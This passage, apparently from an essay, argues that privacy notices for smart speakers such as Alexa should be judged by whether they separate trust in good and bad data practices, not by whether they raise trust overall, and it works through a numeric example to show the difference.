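Suppose people who see no notice rate their trust in both systems at 2.7 out of 5, about the average in the headset experiment. If a notice raises both ratings to 3.5, the improvement is zero and the notice has only reassured people. If it raises the good system's rating to 3.3 and lowers the bad one's to 2.1, the improvement is 1.2, although average trust is still 2.7.

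By this measure, the mention of encryption that reduced worry in the Chinese survey would probably do badly, because it could apply both to a provider that deletes recordings at once and to one that keeps them for years. The phrase "on-device processing" could also fail if companies use it for speakers that transcribe speech locally and upload the text.

A more useful notice for Alexa's current setting might read, "Amazon receives your voice, deletes it after answering and keeps the words for 30 days." Researchers could then test whether people know who receives the recording and what remains a week later, and ask how much they trust the speaker. Some people would probably trust it less after reading the notice. Iqbal, a researcher at Washington University, argued in an interview with the university that a lack of transparency leads to a lack of trust. That may often be true, but it doesn't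 mean more transparency will always increase trust, and it shouldn't increase trust in a product that exposes more than its owners realise.
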